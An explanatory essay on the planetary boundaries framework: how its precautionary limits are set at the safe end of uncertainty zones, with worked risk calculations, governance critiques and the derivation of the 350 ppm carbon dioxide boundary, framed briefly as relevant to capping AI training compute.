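# Planetary Boundaries at the Safe End of Scientific Uncertainty, and What They Offer for an AI Compute Ceiling

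## What a planetary boundary is and how it differs from a threshold

The planetary boundaries framework is a set of proposed limits on how far human activity should push nine processes that keep the Earth's environment stable. Twenty-nine scientists, including climate scientists, ecologists and oceanographers, put it forward in 2009 in Rockström, Steffen and colleagues' *Planetary Boundaries*, published in *Ecology and Society*, and in a shorter version in *Nature*, *A safe operating space for humanity*. For most of the nine processes they did not know at what point serious harm begins, and for several they had no evidence that a single such point exists, but they still proposed numbers for seven. Governments that wanted to cap the computing power used to train AI models would also have to set a limit before anyone knew where the danger starts.

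The nine processes are climate change; ocean acidification, caused by seawater absorbing carbon dioxide; depletion of the ozone layer; the loading of the air with aerosols (fine particles such as dust and soot); interference with the nitrogen and phosphorus cycles, largely through fertiliser; freshwater use; land-system change, chiefly the conversion of land to crops; biodiversity loss; and chemical pollution. Later versions keep the list but rename some entries. Biodiversity loss became "biosphere integrity", and chemical pollution became "novel entities", which now covers only things that would not exist on Earth without people.

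### The lake and its limit

Nitrogen and phosphorus from farmland can abruptly turn a clear lake turbid, which Rockström and colleagues give as an example of a system with a tipping point. In a hypothetical lake of this kind, ecologists expect the water to turn turbid at somewhere between 10 and 20 tonnes of phosphorus a year, and they cannot narrow the range further.

The yearly inflow of phosphorus is the control variable, the measurable quantity that people limit. The threshold is the inflow at which the lake turns. Suppose it is 14 tonnes, though nobody knows this. The range from 10 to 20 tonnes is the zone of uncertainty. If the people around the lake agree to hold the inflow to 10 tonnes, that is their boundary.

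If the inflow rises to 12 tonnes, the community has transgressed its boundary of 10, but the water is still clear. At 15 tonnes, it has also passed the threshold of 14. At 12 tonnes, the community can't tell from the clear water whether the threshold is two tonnes away or eight. The lake turns at 14 regardless of what anyone believes or wants, but people chose the boundary, and a community willing to take more risk might have chosen 13 from the same data.

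Rockström and colleagues define thresholds as "non-linear transitions in the functioning of coupled human–environmental systems" and call them intrinsic features of those systems. In their example, warming melts bright Arctic sea ice, the darker water underneath absorbs more sunlight, and more ice melts. They define boundaries as "human-determined values of the control variable", set at a "safe" distance from a threshold or, where no threshold is known, from a dangerous level. They say choosing this distance involves a judgement about how a society wants to deal with risk.

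They used a single rule to set that distance. Each boundary sits at "our assessment of the lower end of the uncertainty zone", a precautionary choice. The lower end is the edge nearest to safety. For the lake, that is the smallest number in the zone, 10. For a quantity that causes harm when it falls, such as the seawater minerals that corals use to build their skeletons, it is the highest number. The rule depends on two human judgments. People choose which end of the zone to use, and experts estimate where the zone lies, which a different panel could draw elsewhere.

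The zone of uncertainty is wide, and more measurement would only partly narrow it. Scientists know too little about the thresholds themselves, but even with better knowledge, complex systems would behave unpredictably and other processes would feed back on the control variable. Time adds uncertainty that the lake example doesn't show. A system may tolerate being past a critical value for a while and change state only if it stays there too long, and nobody knows how long is too long.

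Values also shaped the list of processes. Rockström and colleagues say they set boundaries only for processes that could trigger abrupt or irreversible change within an "ethical time horizon", short enough to bear on decisions today and long enough to cover many generations. A process that could cause such change only in the very distant future would not qualify, even if the science were certain.

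The planetary boundaries researchers chose control variables pragmatically, looking for quantities that apply to all the sub-systems under one heading, track change reliably, and have good data. For biodiversity they used the final damage, the rate at which species die out. For the oceans they used a chemical proxy, the degree to which seawater is saturated with aragonite, a mineral in many shells. For phosphorus they used the human pressure itself, the amount that flows into the sea. A boundary may therefore be set close to the harm or several causal steps before it.

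### What the boundaries protect

The planetary boundaries framework uses the Holocene, the warm and unusually steady period of roughly 11,700 years since the last ice age, as its reference state for judging how much change is too much. Farming and cities arose during the Holocene, and societies have developed around its climate and rainfall ever since. *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries* (Richardson, Steffen and colleagues, 2023), the most recent full revision of the framework, reports that from about 9,000 years ago until the Industrial Revolution, the global mean temperature varied by only half a degree Celsius either way and the yearly growth of plants on land varied by about 2 percent.

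Planetary boundaries are meant to keep the Earth in a Holocene-like state, but most of them lie outside the range that the control variable covered before industrialization. Richardson and colleagues set them there because they think the Earth can absorb some disturbance. For carbon dioxide, the pre-industrial level was about 280 parts per million and the boundary is 350. They claim that the planet would probably stay in a Holocene-like state if people respected every boundary, even with several variables at values that never occurred in the Holocene.

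The safe operating space is the region in which all the control variables are on the safe side at once. The 2009 paper set each boundary on the assumption, which it called strong, that no other boundary is transgressed. By its own count three already were, so the assumption was false at publication. An overfished lake may change state at a lower phosphorus load than a healthy one, and crossing one planetary boundary may likewise lower the safe limit for another. The paper cites a simulation, which it concedes is extreme, in which clearing the world's tropical forests down to bare ground changed temperatures as far away as Tibet, in a region whose glaciers are a main source of water for some 500 million people. The paper did not analyse the interactions systematically, but its examples suggested that many would shrink the safe space, which is a reason to treat the published numbers as generous.

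### Processes with a global threshold, and processes without one

In a diagram with two panels, the 2009 authors separated two situations that the lake example runs together.

Some processes have a threshold for a whole continent or for the globe, and when the control variable reaches it, the system changes state. The standard example is the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets, which would be committed to melting if the amount of extra trapped heat stayed above some level. Scientists do not know that level exactly, and it can shift as other conditions change, so they estimate a range. The planetary boundary is set at the safe end of that range.

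The other panel shows processes with no known global threshold. Harm grows as the control variable moves, and it can become planetary in two ways. Many local systems may each cross their own thresholds, with serious combined losses. Or the decline may weaken the planet's resistance to thresholds in other processes, which is why the 2009 paper uses the term "slow variable". Clearing forest, for example, reduces the carbon stored on land, which brings the climate thresholds nearer. The paper describes a global threshold for land as unlikely and regional ones as likely. In the Amazon, for instance, a small amount of extra clearing might one day tip the basin from rainforest into dry savanna. The paper proposes that crops should cover no more than 15 percent of the world's ice-free land, with a zone of uncertainty from 15 to 20 percent. Crops then covered about 12 percent, which left room for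 roughly 400 million hectares more.

The diagram uses "zone of uncertainty" to mean different things in its two panels. An ice sheet has a threshold that scientists could in principle locate, and better research should narrow the zone around it. Cropland has no such threshold at the global scale, so even with complete knowledge of every forest, somebody would still have to decide how much accumulated loss counts as dangerous. Of the seven boundaries it quantified, the framework classed freshwater use, land-system change, biodiversity loss and the nitrogen half of the nutrient boundary as slow variables of this second kind. Critics have objected most strongly to the framework's treatment of these processes.

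The paper expressed some confidence in three of its seven boundary values and described the other four as tentative, "some of them only our best guesses". It could not suggest values for aerosols or chemical pollution.

### From uncertainty to increasing risk

In their 2015 revision, published in *Science*, Will Steffen and colleagues kept the phrase "zone of uncertainty" and added "increasing risk" in brackets. They coloured the zone yellow, between a green safe operating space and a red zone of high risk. In 2023 Richardson and colleagues dropped "uncertainty" and called it the zone of increasing risk, meaning the risk that the Earth loses its Holocene-like character. They explained that the zone's position depends on more than what people usually call scientific uncertainty.

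Renaming the "zone of uncertainty" the "zone of increasing risk" changes how one reads a position inside it. The old name suggests that the zone contains a threshold, which we may or may not have already crossed. The new name suggests that conditions get worse with every step further into the zone. This suits cropland or nitrogen, where there may be no threshold. It suits an ice sheet less well, because there the rising risk largely reflects our ignorance of where the threshold is.

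Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026), an interactive companion to the latest yearly assessment, calls the far edge of the zone the "High-Risk Line". In the 2023 scheme, Richardson and colleagues hold with high confidence that beyond this edge the planet has left the conditions of a warm period like the Holocene. The line looks more precise than the science behind it. The team wrote that nobody can sharply separate "increasing" from "high" risk because no comprehensive theory identifies the point of transition, so they borrowed the graded colours of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's "burning embers" charts.

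They also wrote that boundary positions, which sit at the near edge of the zone of uncertainty, "do not demarcate or predict singular threshold shifts" in the state of the Earth. Crossing a boundary means entering that zone, where a threshold may lie ahead, may already have been crossed, or may not exist. According to The Irish Times' *First planetary health check issues Earth red alert* (2024), the scientists who ran the first yearly assessment that year said that a breach does not mean drastic change overnight but marks entry into territory of rising risk.

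The 2009 paper allowed that humanity had room to manoeuvre if it did not transgress the boundaries "for too long", but could not specify how long that was. It suggested that fast responses, such as the loss of Arctic sea ice, had begun after a couple of decades beyond the climate boundary. Land ice responds far more slowly, so its apparent stability is weak evidence that the threshold has not been crossed.

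### How many boundaries people have transgressed

The number of transgressed boundaries has risen from three in 2009 to four in 2015, six in 2023 and seven now. Since 2024 the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research has published a yearly update, the Planetary Health Check. DKKV's *Planetary Health Check 2025*, a German summary of the second edition, dates the seventh transgression, ocean acidification, to 2025. Caesar, Rockström and colleagues published *Planetary Health Check 2026* on 21 September 2026, and the project's site still gives the total as seven. Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, reports that climate change, biosphere integrity, the nutrient cycles and novel entities are in the high-risk zone.

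| Process | 2009 | 2015 | 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | past | past | past | past, high-risk zone |
| Biodiversity loss / biosphere integrity | past | past | past | past, high-risk zone |
| Nitrogen and phosphorus cycles | past (nitrogen) | past | past | past, high-risk zone |
| Chemical pollution / novel entities | no value set | no value set | past | past, high-risk zone |
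| Land-system change | inside | past | past | past, increasing risk |
| Fresh water | inside | inside | past | past, increasing risk |
| Ocean acidification | inside | inside | inside | past, increasing risk |
| Ozone depletion | inside | inside | inside | inside |
| Aerosols | no value set | no global value set | inside globally | inside globally |
| **Total past** | **3** | **4** | **6** | **7** |

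The bottom row is a poor record of decline because the boundaries and the ways of measuring them changed over time. Chemical pollution could not have entered the count in 2009, because it had no boundary to transgress. Land moved from "inside" to "past" when the control variable changed from the area of cropland to the area of surviving forest, and the measure for fresh water changed too. In 2023, Richardson and colleagues introduced a second control variable for the biosphere, the share of plant growth that people harvest or prevent. They set its boundary at 10 percent of the Holocene level and calculated that humanity had passed it in the late nineteenth century, more than a hundred years before they drew it. To support the number, they cite large declines in the state of the living world over recent decades, not an abrupt global flip.

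Changes in the individual variables are better evidence of decline. By 2023, transgression had deepened for every boundary that earlier versions had found overstepped, and in 2026, according to Down To Earth, all seven transgressed boundaries were worsening.

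## Why the boundary is put at the lower end of the uncertain range

Rockström and colleagues placed each limit at the lower end of its zone of uncertainty, rather than in the middle or at the far edge. This makes sense if setting a limit too high is a worse mistake than setting it too low. A limit that is too low makes people give up fertiliser, cropland or fuel that they could have used without harm, while one that is too high may let them push part of the Earth system into a worse state and be unable to bring it back.

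Crossing a threshold is hardest to reverse in systems with two stable states. The *Supplementary Information* to Rockström (2009) describes these systems with response curves that fold back on themselves. Such a lake can be clear or turbid at the same phosphorus inflow, depending on its past. Suppose the lake from the earlier example turns turbid at 14 tonnes a year but clears again only when the inflow falls to 6. A community that exceeded the threshold by one tonne would have to cut the inflow by nine tonnes to make the lake clear again. Close to the threshold, a small disturbance can make the lake turbid even if the inflow stays the same.

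People also can't count on noticing a threshold as they approach it, because the slow processes that keep the planet stable hide it. Rockström and colleagues warned that these processes "lull us into a false sense of security". All this favours caution, but it doesn't determine how much caution is needed.

### What earlier rules offered

Regulators and economists had faced the same question for decades, and Rockström used the supplement to compare their answers with the new framework. The precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act against a serious threat before scientists have proved it, gave little help with numbers, since reviews had found hardly any precise or quantitative interpretations of it.

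European governments had a more definite tool in critical loads, which they use to control air pollution that crosses borders. A critical load is the amount of a pollutant below which, as far as anyone knows, sensitive parts of the environment suffer no significant harm. The published definition doesn't specify whether the limit falls before any detectable damage or where damage first becomes measurable, so regulators can read it either way.

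The closest precedent was the tolerable windows approach, which the German Advisory Council on Global Change introduced in 1995. The council started from outcomes that people would find intolerable and worked backwards to the emissions that would avoid them. It took the range of global temperatures in the late Quaternary, the recent geological period of ice ages and warm intervals, and extended it by half a degree at each end, to 9.9–16.6 °C. It also ruled out warming faster than 0.2 °C per decade and climate policies costing more than 5 percent of the world's economic output. Biermann and Kim (2020) point out in *The Boundaries of the Planetary Boundary Framework* that Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, who led the council's work, later co-authored the 2009 paper.

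The council widened its window to avoid making overly pessimistic demands on climate policy, while Rockström and colleagues tightened their limits. The council also gave cost the same weight as nature, and Rockström and colleagues gave it none. They found no common guideline in any of these traditions for the probability of harm at which to set a limit, and they called for more research on how regulators set standards in practice. In the meantime, they would take a "strongly precautionary approach" and use the lower bound. The lower end was therefore partly a default, adopted because nobody had a better-founded rule.

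### Minimax and the California condor

A planetary boundary is much like an older rule, applied on a larger scale. In 1952 the resource economist S. V. Ciriacy-Wantrup formally argued for a safe minimum standard for resources that have what he called a critical zone. A species can recover from losing many of its members, but below some number any further loss may be irreversible. Bishop and Scott explain in *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics* that his standard amounts to staying out of that zone. Ciriacy-Wantrup also applied it to farmland and water quality.

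The argument for it came from game theory. A minimax player picks the move whose worst possible result is least bad, regardless of how likely that result is. If extinction might cost society an enormous sum and protection costs little, minimax favours protection.

Bishop (1977), in *The Economics of Endangered Species*, applied this approach to the California condor, a vulture with about 50 birds left. Its last major nesting area looked promising for oil and gas, and exploration there would almost certainly have driven the species extinct. He estimated that protecting the condor meant forgoing benefits of about $3 million a year, and thought this estimate was probably too high, but nobody could estimate what the condor might one day be worth.

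Bishop saw two faults in pure minimax. If the largest possible loss from extinction were $300 million, the rule would have society spend as much as $299,999,999 to avoid it, however unlikely that loss was. It also assumes that people know how large the worst loss could be, which they don't with an extinct species. Bishop modified the rule to match how people insure their houses. They buy the policy if it is cheap and live with the risk if it costs too much. Under his rule, society should keep the safe minimum standard unless the social cost is unacceptably large. He left the decision on the condor to society, but pointed out that $3 million was perhaps one percent of what Americans spent on chewing gum.

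The modified rule doesn't set the level at which a cost becomes unacceptable. Bishop (1978), in *Endangered Species and Uncertainty*, treated that as a question of how to share burdens between generations. *Endangered species and the safe minimum standard*, which he later wrote with Ready, shows that two equally plausible games describe the choice, and that preservation wins in one and extinction in the other. It concludes that game theory cannot justify the standard, however appealing it is. Bishop and Scott still defend the standard as a "soft constraint" for decisions in which people do not even know all the possible outcomes, a condition they call nescience. On their account, the present generation can use it to see what it would have to pay to avoid passing the uncertainty on.

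The planetary boundaries framework adopted Bishop's standard without his exception for unacceptable cost. Rockström wrote that the ecological boundaries should be "non-negotiable" and that social and economic development should take place within them. How much the missing exception matters depends on how often it would apply.

### When the lower end is the best choice

A short calculation shows when. Take the lake again, with a zone of uncertainty that runs from a = 10 to b = 20 tonnes of phosphorus a year. Suppose that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the zone, that each tonne farmers may release is worth v to them, and that a turned lake costs L. The community picks a limit, c, and the farmers use all of it. Compared with a limit at a, they gain v(c − a). The chance that the threshold lies below c is (c − a)/(b − a). The expected value of the limit is therefore

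v(c − a) − L(c − a)/(b − a) = (c − a) × [v − L/(b − a)]

The square bracket does not contain c. Each extra tonne brings the same gain, v, and the same expected loss, L/(b − a), because each adds the same probability that the lake turns. A limit between a and b therefore never beats both ends. If the expected loss is larger than the gain, every tonne beyond a is a mistake, and the best limit is a. This happens when L is greater than v(b − a), which means that the loss of the lake would outweigh what the whole zone is worth to the farmers. If the gain is larger, the best limit is b, at which the lake is certain to turn.

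Suppose each tonne is worth $1 million, so the whole zone is worth $10 million. If a turned lake costs $30 million, each extra tonne carries an expected cost of $3 million and the community should stop at 10 tonnes. If it costs only $6 million, the community does best to accept that the lake will turn and let the farmers release 20 tonnes, which leaves it $4 million ahead.

Minimax gives the same answer. For any limit above 10 tonnes, the worst case is that the lake turns, and in that case the farmers do best with the full 20 tonnes. The choice is again between a limit of 10, which gains nothing, and a limit of 20, which in the worst case gains $10 million minus the cost of the lake.

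The two methods can give different limits when the threshold is more likely to lie in some parts of the zone than in others. Suppose experts see a 90% chance that the threshold is between 18 and 20 tonnes, and a 10% chance that it is between 10 and 18. With a loss of $30 million, raising the limit from 10 to 18 gains $8 million and adds an expected cost of $3 million. The limit with the best expected value is now 18, while minimax would still set it at 10. The case for the lower end depends heavily on whether the threshold is as likely to be near one edge as the other, and a zone published as two numbers does not include that information.

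Other changes to the assumptions also weaken the case for the lower end. The first tonnes of fertiliser usually do more good than the last. If the first extra tonne is worth $5 million and each further tonne is worth less, the community should keep adding fertiliser until the next tonne is worth no more than its expected cost of $3 million, so the best limit lies inside the zone. There may also be no threshold to cross. If the chance that the zone contains one is p, the loss must exceed v(b − a)/p for the lower end to be the best limit. At one chance in ten, the loss must be more than ten times what the zone is worth. This matters for slow variables such as land use, which may have no threshold. The case for limiting them rests on gradual harm, and the calculation then gives no special reason to choose the lower end.

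The case for the framework's rule is strongest where the possible loss is vast and the zone of uncertainty contains little that people need. How the probability is spread across the zone then makes almost no difference.

### When the zone has no sharp edge

The calculation also depends on a sharp edge at a, with no risk below it and substantial risk just above. If the risk instead rises slowly from zero there, the first step past a adds almost no risk, and the best limit lies slightly above a. In most real cases, experts could not name a point of zero risk. Their beliefs would look more like a bell curve, with a little probability far below the middle.

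Suppose they think the lake's threshold is most likely near 15 tonnes, and their uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, so that they give about two chances in three to the range from 12 to 18. "The lower end" now has no fixed meaning. Somebody has to say what chance of crossing is acceptable, and the limit follows from that:

| Accepted chance that the limit is above the threshold | Limit, tonnes a year |
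|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 11.2 |
| 1 in 20 | 10.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 8.0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.8 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.7 |

The last two rows use risk levels that Rockström reports from existing practice. Health regulators have typically aimed at a risk of one in a million, while environmental regulators have more often accepted an added lifetime risk of one in ten thousand. Both figures concern harm to individual people, and Rockström doubted that they apply to the planet. Experts also know least about the far tail of the curve. A slightly different curve that fits the same evidence would move the bottom row by several tonnes but barely change the 1 in 20 row.

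The best percentile still depends on the loss, L, and the value of a tonne, v. The community should raise the limit until the extra chance of crossing from one more tonne, multiplied by L, equals v. With the earlier figures of $1 million a tonne and $30 million for the lake, and as long as the lake is worth keeping, that puts the limit at 10.0 tonnes, or about the fifth percentile. If the lake is worth $300 million, the limit falls to 6.9 tonnes, where the chance of crossing is about one in 300. So a group that says it will accept a 5 percent risk is also saying roughly how bad it thinks the harm would be compared with what people gain by going further. Rockström and colleagues did not attach a percentile to the lower end when they defined it.

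Some economists have tried to base the boundary on a real change in risk. Margolis and Nævdal (2004), in *Safe Minimum Standards in Dynamic Resource Problems*, object that minimax treats the worst outcome as certain. They replace it with a "risk threshold", the level below which a catastrophe cannot happen. Crossing the threshold makes a catastrophe possible but does not trigger one. The rate of risk rises as the system moves further past the threshold, and the total risk grows with the time spent there. They show that stopping at the risk threshold can be the best policy by ordinary cost-benefit standards. Managers need only minimum estimates of how serious the catastrophe would be and how strongly the risk depends on the state of the system, not the exact point at which the catastrophe would occur.

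That result supports the lower-end rule wherever scientists can name a level that is truly safe. Margolis and Nævdal think scientists can do this for particular ecosystems. In lakes hit by acid rain, for instance, the risk of mass deaths climbs quickly once the pH falls below 4.5. It is harder for the planet because there is only one to study, and Rockström expected reliable probability distributions to be more difficult to construct for global change. Where scientists can't name a safe level, the image of a cliff may mislead. The economist Pannell argued in a blog post, *Ecological thresholds, uncertainty and decision making* (2012), that managers who don't know where a threshold lies should not act as if they were near a cliff, because accounting for the probabilities turns the cliff into "more of a hill slope".

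Margolis and Nævdal observe that once an authority sets a standard and monitors it, the standard becomes a bright line for everyone who has to comply, whether or not the danger changes there. A firm just above the line faces penalties that a firm just below it does not.

### Who decides how much risk to accept

Whoever picks the percentile decides how much risk other people will run. Rockström and colleagues accepted this, writing that a boundary's position depends on "the degree of risk the global community is willing to take" and on how well the affected societies could cope, for example with rising seas. In practice the researchers made the choice for that community. They drew up candidate boundaries at two workshops in Stockholm in April and May 2008 and tested them at a larger one in Tällberg, Sweden, that June. According to the supplement, they also discussed the idea in Tällberg with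 people from business, government and civil society, but that discussion was about whether the overall concept was relevant and valid.

Biermann (2012), in *Planetary boundaries and earth system governance*, welcomed the framework and thought its numbers could become a powerful political narrative, as the 2 °C target had. But he called the boundaries "in the end also a social construct" which political actors need to negotiate. His reason fits the calculation above, because v and L differ between countries. He doubted that a worldwide cap on cropland was a purely scientific matter while a third of children in developing countries were underweight, and a poor country may put a high value on each extra hectare. The same country may also lose the most from a disrupted climate and have the least money to adapt. Rich countries can afford caution, but a strict carbon limit requires the largest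 cuts from them, and poor island states often push for the strictest climate targets. It is therefore hard to predict which countries will want the lower end, and one global value of v or L would hide their disagreement.

Eight years later Biermann and Kim sharpened this criticism. Almost everyone who wrote the 2009 paper was a natural scientist, and they did not systematically seek the views of governments or civil society. Biermann and Kim think that calling the limits natural boundaries matters as much as who sets them. When a government limits the pollutants discharged into a river, officials weigh the pollution against other needs and answer for the result. But if experts call the same limit a natural boundary, officials can only enforce it, and power moves to the experts. This made little difference for the ozone layer, since hardly anyone disputed the goal of restoring it fully. Biermann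 and Kim see the problem in fresh water, land and possibly climate, where human needs are at stake and the damage depends on where it happens.

The framework's developers have replied mainly by separating the setting of boundaries from political decisions about how to respond to them. In the 2015 revision, as Biermann and Kim report, Steffen and colleagues wrote that the framework "does not dictate how societies should develop", which is a political decision that must take equity into account. Åsa Persson, a co-author of the 2009 paper, and Jonathan Pickering proposed that boundaries should emerge from a repeated dialogue, and that governments should then negotiate "planetary targets", which may differ from the boundaries. Biermann and Kim called this a forceful defence but thought it remained to be seen whether the framework could support it democratically.

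This division between experts and governments is sensible, but it starts one step too late. By the time governments negotiate a target, the experts have already built their own tolerance for risk into the boundary, and newspapers count a crossing from there. The 2009 paper gave carbon dioxide a zone of uncertainty from 350 to 550 parts per million, when the air held 387, so humanity had crossed the climate boundary only if it was drawn at the lower edge. Rockström and colleagues published both edges, so a government with a different tolerance for risk could draw its own line. It would have had a freer choice if they had also estimated how likely harm was at several points in between.

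### Limits that assume every other limit holds

Even if everyone agreed on a percentile, it would protect people less than it seems to, because each boundary is set on the assumption that the others hold. If one is crossed, another's zone of uncertainty can shift to lower values, so a limit set at the safe end of that zone can end up in the middle of it.

Borneo's rainforest is an example of such a slide. The droughts of El Niño, a recurring warming of the Pacific, used to trigger its trees to reproduce all at once. After loggers and oil palm growers broke up the forest, the droughts began to destroy it instead of renewing it. By one estimate, fires during the 1997 El Niño released 0.81 to 2.57 billion tonnes of carbon, equal to 13 to 40 percent of a year's global emissions from fossil fuels. In Rockström's view, damage to land and biodiversity left the forest less able to withstand an extreme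 climate event, so the safe space for the climate shrank too.

Risks add up even when the boundaries don't affect each other. Suppose each of nine limits has an independent 5 percent chance of lying beyond its threshold, and humanity goes right up to every limit. The chance of crossing at least one threshold is then 37 percent. To keep the combined risk near 5 percent, each limit would have to be set so that its own chance of lying beyond its threshold is about half a percent. Putting every boundary at the lower end of its own uncertain range does not make this correction.

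Getting back within one boundary can use up the room left under another. The 2009 limit on fresh water was 4,000 cubic kilometres of river water a year, and people were consuming about 2,600. Rockström expected farms, industry and cities to need another 400 to 800 by 2050. He estimated that the new forests needed to bring carbon dioxide back to its boundary would consume roughly another 1,000, though the underlying range was wide. The total would be between 4,000 and 4,400, so meeting the climate boundary would bring water use to its limit or past it. The limit of 4,000 also assumed that climate change would not reduce rainfall, which Rockström called "obviously optimistic".

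## Climate change: 350 ppm of carbon dioxide

Of the nine processes, climate has the strongest evidence for a threshold, because geologists know that the Earth has at times had no great ice sheets. The lower-end rule is therefore most likely to work here. Rockström and colleagues measured pressure on the climate mainly by the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, in parts per million (ppm). They set the boundary at 350 ppm, when the concentration was already 387 ppm.

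### From ancient ice to a number

The 350 ppm boundary comes largely from *Target Atmospheric CO2* (2008), by James Hansen, a NASA climatologist who also co-authored the 2009 planetary boundaries paper, and colleagues. The argument starts from climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows when carbon dioxide doubles. Climate models of the time gave an estimate of about 3 °C, with a range of 2 to 4.5 °C. They included only fast feedbacks, such as extra water vapour in warmer air and the loss of sea ice.

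Hansen's group compared the coldest part of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, with the Holocene. Over that interval the ice sheets shrank, vegetation spread and the sea flooded coastal plains, and these slow changes added to the warming. With them included, sensitivity came to about 6 °C, with a range of 4 to 8. Applying both figures to a pre-industrial level of 278 ppm gives the eventual warming at each concentration, from carbon dioxide alone:

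| Carbon dioxide | Fast feedbacks only | Slow feedbacks included |
|---|---|---|
| 350 ppm | 1.0 °C | 2.0 °C |
| 387 ppm (2009) | 1.4 °C | 2.9 °C |
| 426 ppm (2026) | 1.8 °C | 3.7 °C |
| 450 ppm | 2.1 °C | 4.2 °C |
| 550 ppm | 3.0 °C | 5.9 °C |

The right-hand column takes centuries or longer to arrive, since ice sheets melt slowly.

Hansen's group then looked back over the past 65 million years. The Earth cooled for much of that time, and they attributed most of the cooling to falling carbon dioxide. Large ice sheets appeared on Antarctica about 34 million years ago and in the north less than 10 million years ago. By their estimate, the planet was largely free of ice until carbon dioxide fell to 450 ppm, give or take 100. Rockström and colleagues reasoned that if ice formed as carbon dioxide fell through that range, it might eventually disappear as carbon dioxide rose through it. That gave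 a zone of uncertainty from 350 to 550 ppm, and their rule put the boundary at 350. Hansen's group had already recommended a cut to 350 ppm at most, and probably lower.

The supplement added evidence from the climate of 2009. Rockström reported that Greenland was losing about 150 billion tonnes of ice a year and West Antarctica about 100 billion, and that the subtropical zones had moved four degrees of latitude towards the poles. The climate had not finished responding to 387 ppm, so more change was to come. These observations are good evidence that 387 ppm was too high to keep a Holocene climate, but they give little reason to set the boundary at 350 ppm rather than 330 or 370.

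### How firm is the ancient evidence?

The weakest step in the argument is using Hansen's range, which describes ice forming as carbon dioxide fell, to set a boundary meant to stop ice melting as carbon dioxide rises. An ice sheet's high, white surface helps keep it cold, so it may survive at a concentration at which no new sheet would form. The lake in the earlier example behaves in the same way. If ice sheets do too, they melt at a higher concentration than the one at which they formed, and the 350 ppm boundary is more cautious than it looks. Rockström acknowledged that scientists had reached no consensus on this, but argued that the ice could come and go within the 350–550 ppm range, citing evidence that the Antarctic glaciation may have reversed for a time about 26 million years ago.

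The position of the range is also open to dispute. In *Thresholds for Cenozoic bipolar glaciation* (2008), Robert DeConto and colleagues used a climate and ice-sheet model to estimate that glaciation could begin at about 750 ppm in Antarctica and about 280 ppm in the Northern Hemisphere. The Antarctic figure is well above Hansen's range, and the northern one is the pre-industrial level. A panel that relied on this model would have drawn a different zone, and the lower end would have depended on which ice sheet the panel wanted to protect.

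Evidence from the last warm period, however, suggests that 350 ppm is not especially cautious for the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets. Between about 130,000 and 125,000 years ago, seas stood 4 to 6 metres higher than now, so large parts of both ice sheets must have melted, even though carbon dioxide was close to its pre-industrial level. The Arctic received roughly 11 percent more summer sunlight then, but Rockström argued that sunlight alone could not explain the warmth and that feedbacks must have amplified it.

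Rockström and colleagues also did not say what probability the 100 ppm margin represents. If it is one standard deviation of a bell curve, the chance that the threshold lies below 350 ppm is about one in six. If it is two, the chance is about one in 44. Both readings give the same published boundary, but a government might reasonably accept the smaller risk and refuse the larger.

### The extra energy the Earth traps

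Like carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide trap heat, while many aerosols cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. Rockström and colleagues therefore added radiative forcing, a control variable that covers all of them. It measures the change since pre-industrial times in the balance between the energy reaching the Earth and the energy leaving it. They put the boundary at +1.0 watts per square metre, which corresponds to slightly less than 1 °C of warming, with a zone of uncertainty from 1.0 to 1.5.

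In 2009 the cooling from aerosols roughly cancelled the warming from greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide, so the forcing from carbon dioxide alone was close to the total. Rockström called this relationship "fortuitous" and warned that it might not last. Cleaner city air, for instance, would raise total forcing even if carbon dioxide stayed the same.

The two zones do not match, however. Climate scientists convert a carbon dioxide concentration C into forcing with a standard approximation:

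forcing = 5.35 × ln(C/278)

Rockström noted that 350 ppm of carbon dioxide produces a forcing of 1.23 watts per square metre, which is already above the forcing boundary. The upper end of the forcing zone, 1.5 watts per square metre, corresponds to about 368 ppm, and the upper end of the 2009 carbon dioxide zone, 550 ppm, to about 3.7 watts per square metre. Rockström and colleagues gave no separate argument for ending the forcing zone at 1.5.

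As a result, the same climate looked very different on the two measures. At 387 ppm, carbon dioxide was less than a fifth of the way across its zone of uncertainty. The main paper put net forcing at +1.6 watts per square metre, already past the far edge of its zone, although the uncertainty ran from 0.6 to 2.4 and the supplement gave about 1.5.

### The upper edge moves and the lower edge stays

In the 2015 revision, Steffen and colleagues cut the upper edge of the carbon dioxide zone from 550 to 450 ppm but left the boundary at 350 ppm and the forcing zone unchanged. They argued that evidence for a narrower zone had accumulated and that the climate was already changing at the concentration at the time, with longer and more intense heat waves, heavier rainfall in many regions, worse drought in some, and faster loss of ice from Greenland and Antarctica. The main text does not derive 450 ppm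 from these observations. On the fast-feedback estimate, 450 ppm would eventually cause about 2 °C of warming, which is near the familiar political limit, but Steffen and colleagues did not give that as their reason.

Scientists have grounds for lowering the upper edge of a zone when harm appears early. They also have grounds for raising the lower edge when a system stays healthy under pressure, but only if the system responds quickly. A lake that has stayed clear for decades at 12 tonnes of phosphorus probably doesn't turn murky at 11. Ice sheets respond too slowly for their survival so far to show that 350 ppm was too strict.

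The framework's successive readings show how far both variables have moved:

| Edition | Carbon dioxide | Radiative forcing, W/m² | Far edge of the carbon dioxide zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 387 ppm | +1.6 | 550 ppm |
| 2015 | 399 ppm | +2.3 | 450 ppm |
| 2023 | 417 ppm | +2.91 | 450 ppm |
| 2025 | 423 ppm | +2.97 | 450 ppm |
| 2026 | 426 ppm | +3.1 | 450 ppm |

The 2025 row is from the executive summary of the Potsdam Institute's *Planetary Health Check 2025*, and the 2026 row is from Globaïa's *A Living Planet* (2026), another companion to the yearly assessment. *Årliga hälsoundersökningen gjord* (2026), an article in the Swedish environmental magazine Miljö & Utveckling, also gives 426 ppm.

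Part of the increase in forcing between 2009 and 2015 reflects better measurement, because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) concluded that aerosols cool the planet less than it had thought. The rest is real growth. Carbon dioxide now accounts for about 2.3 of the 3.1 watts per square meter, so the other forcings no longer cancel out as they did in 2009.

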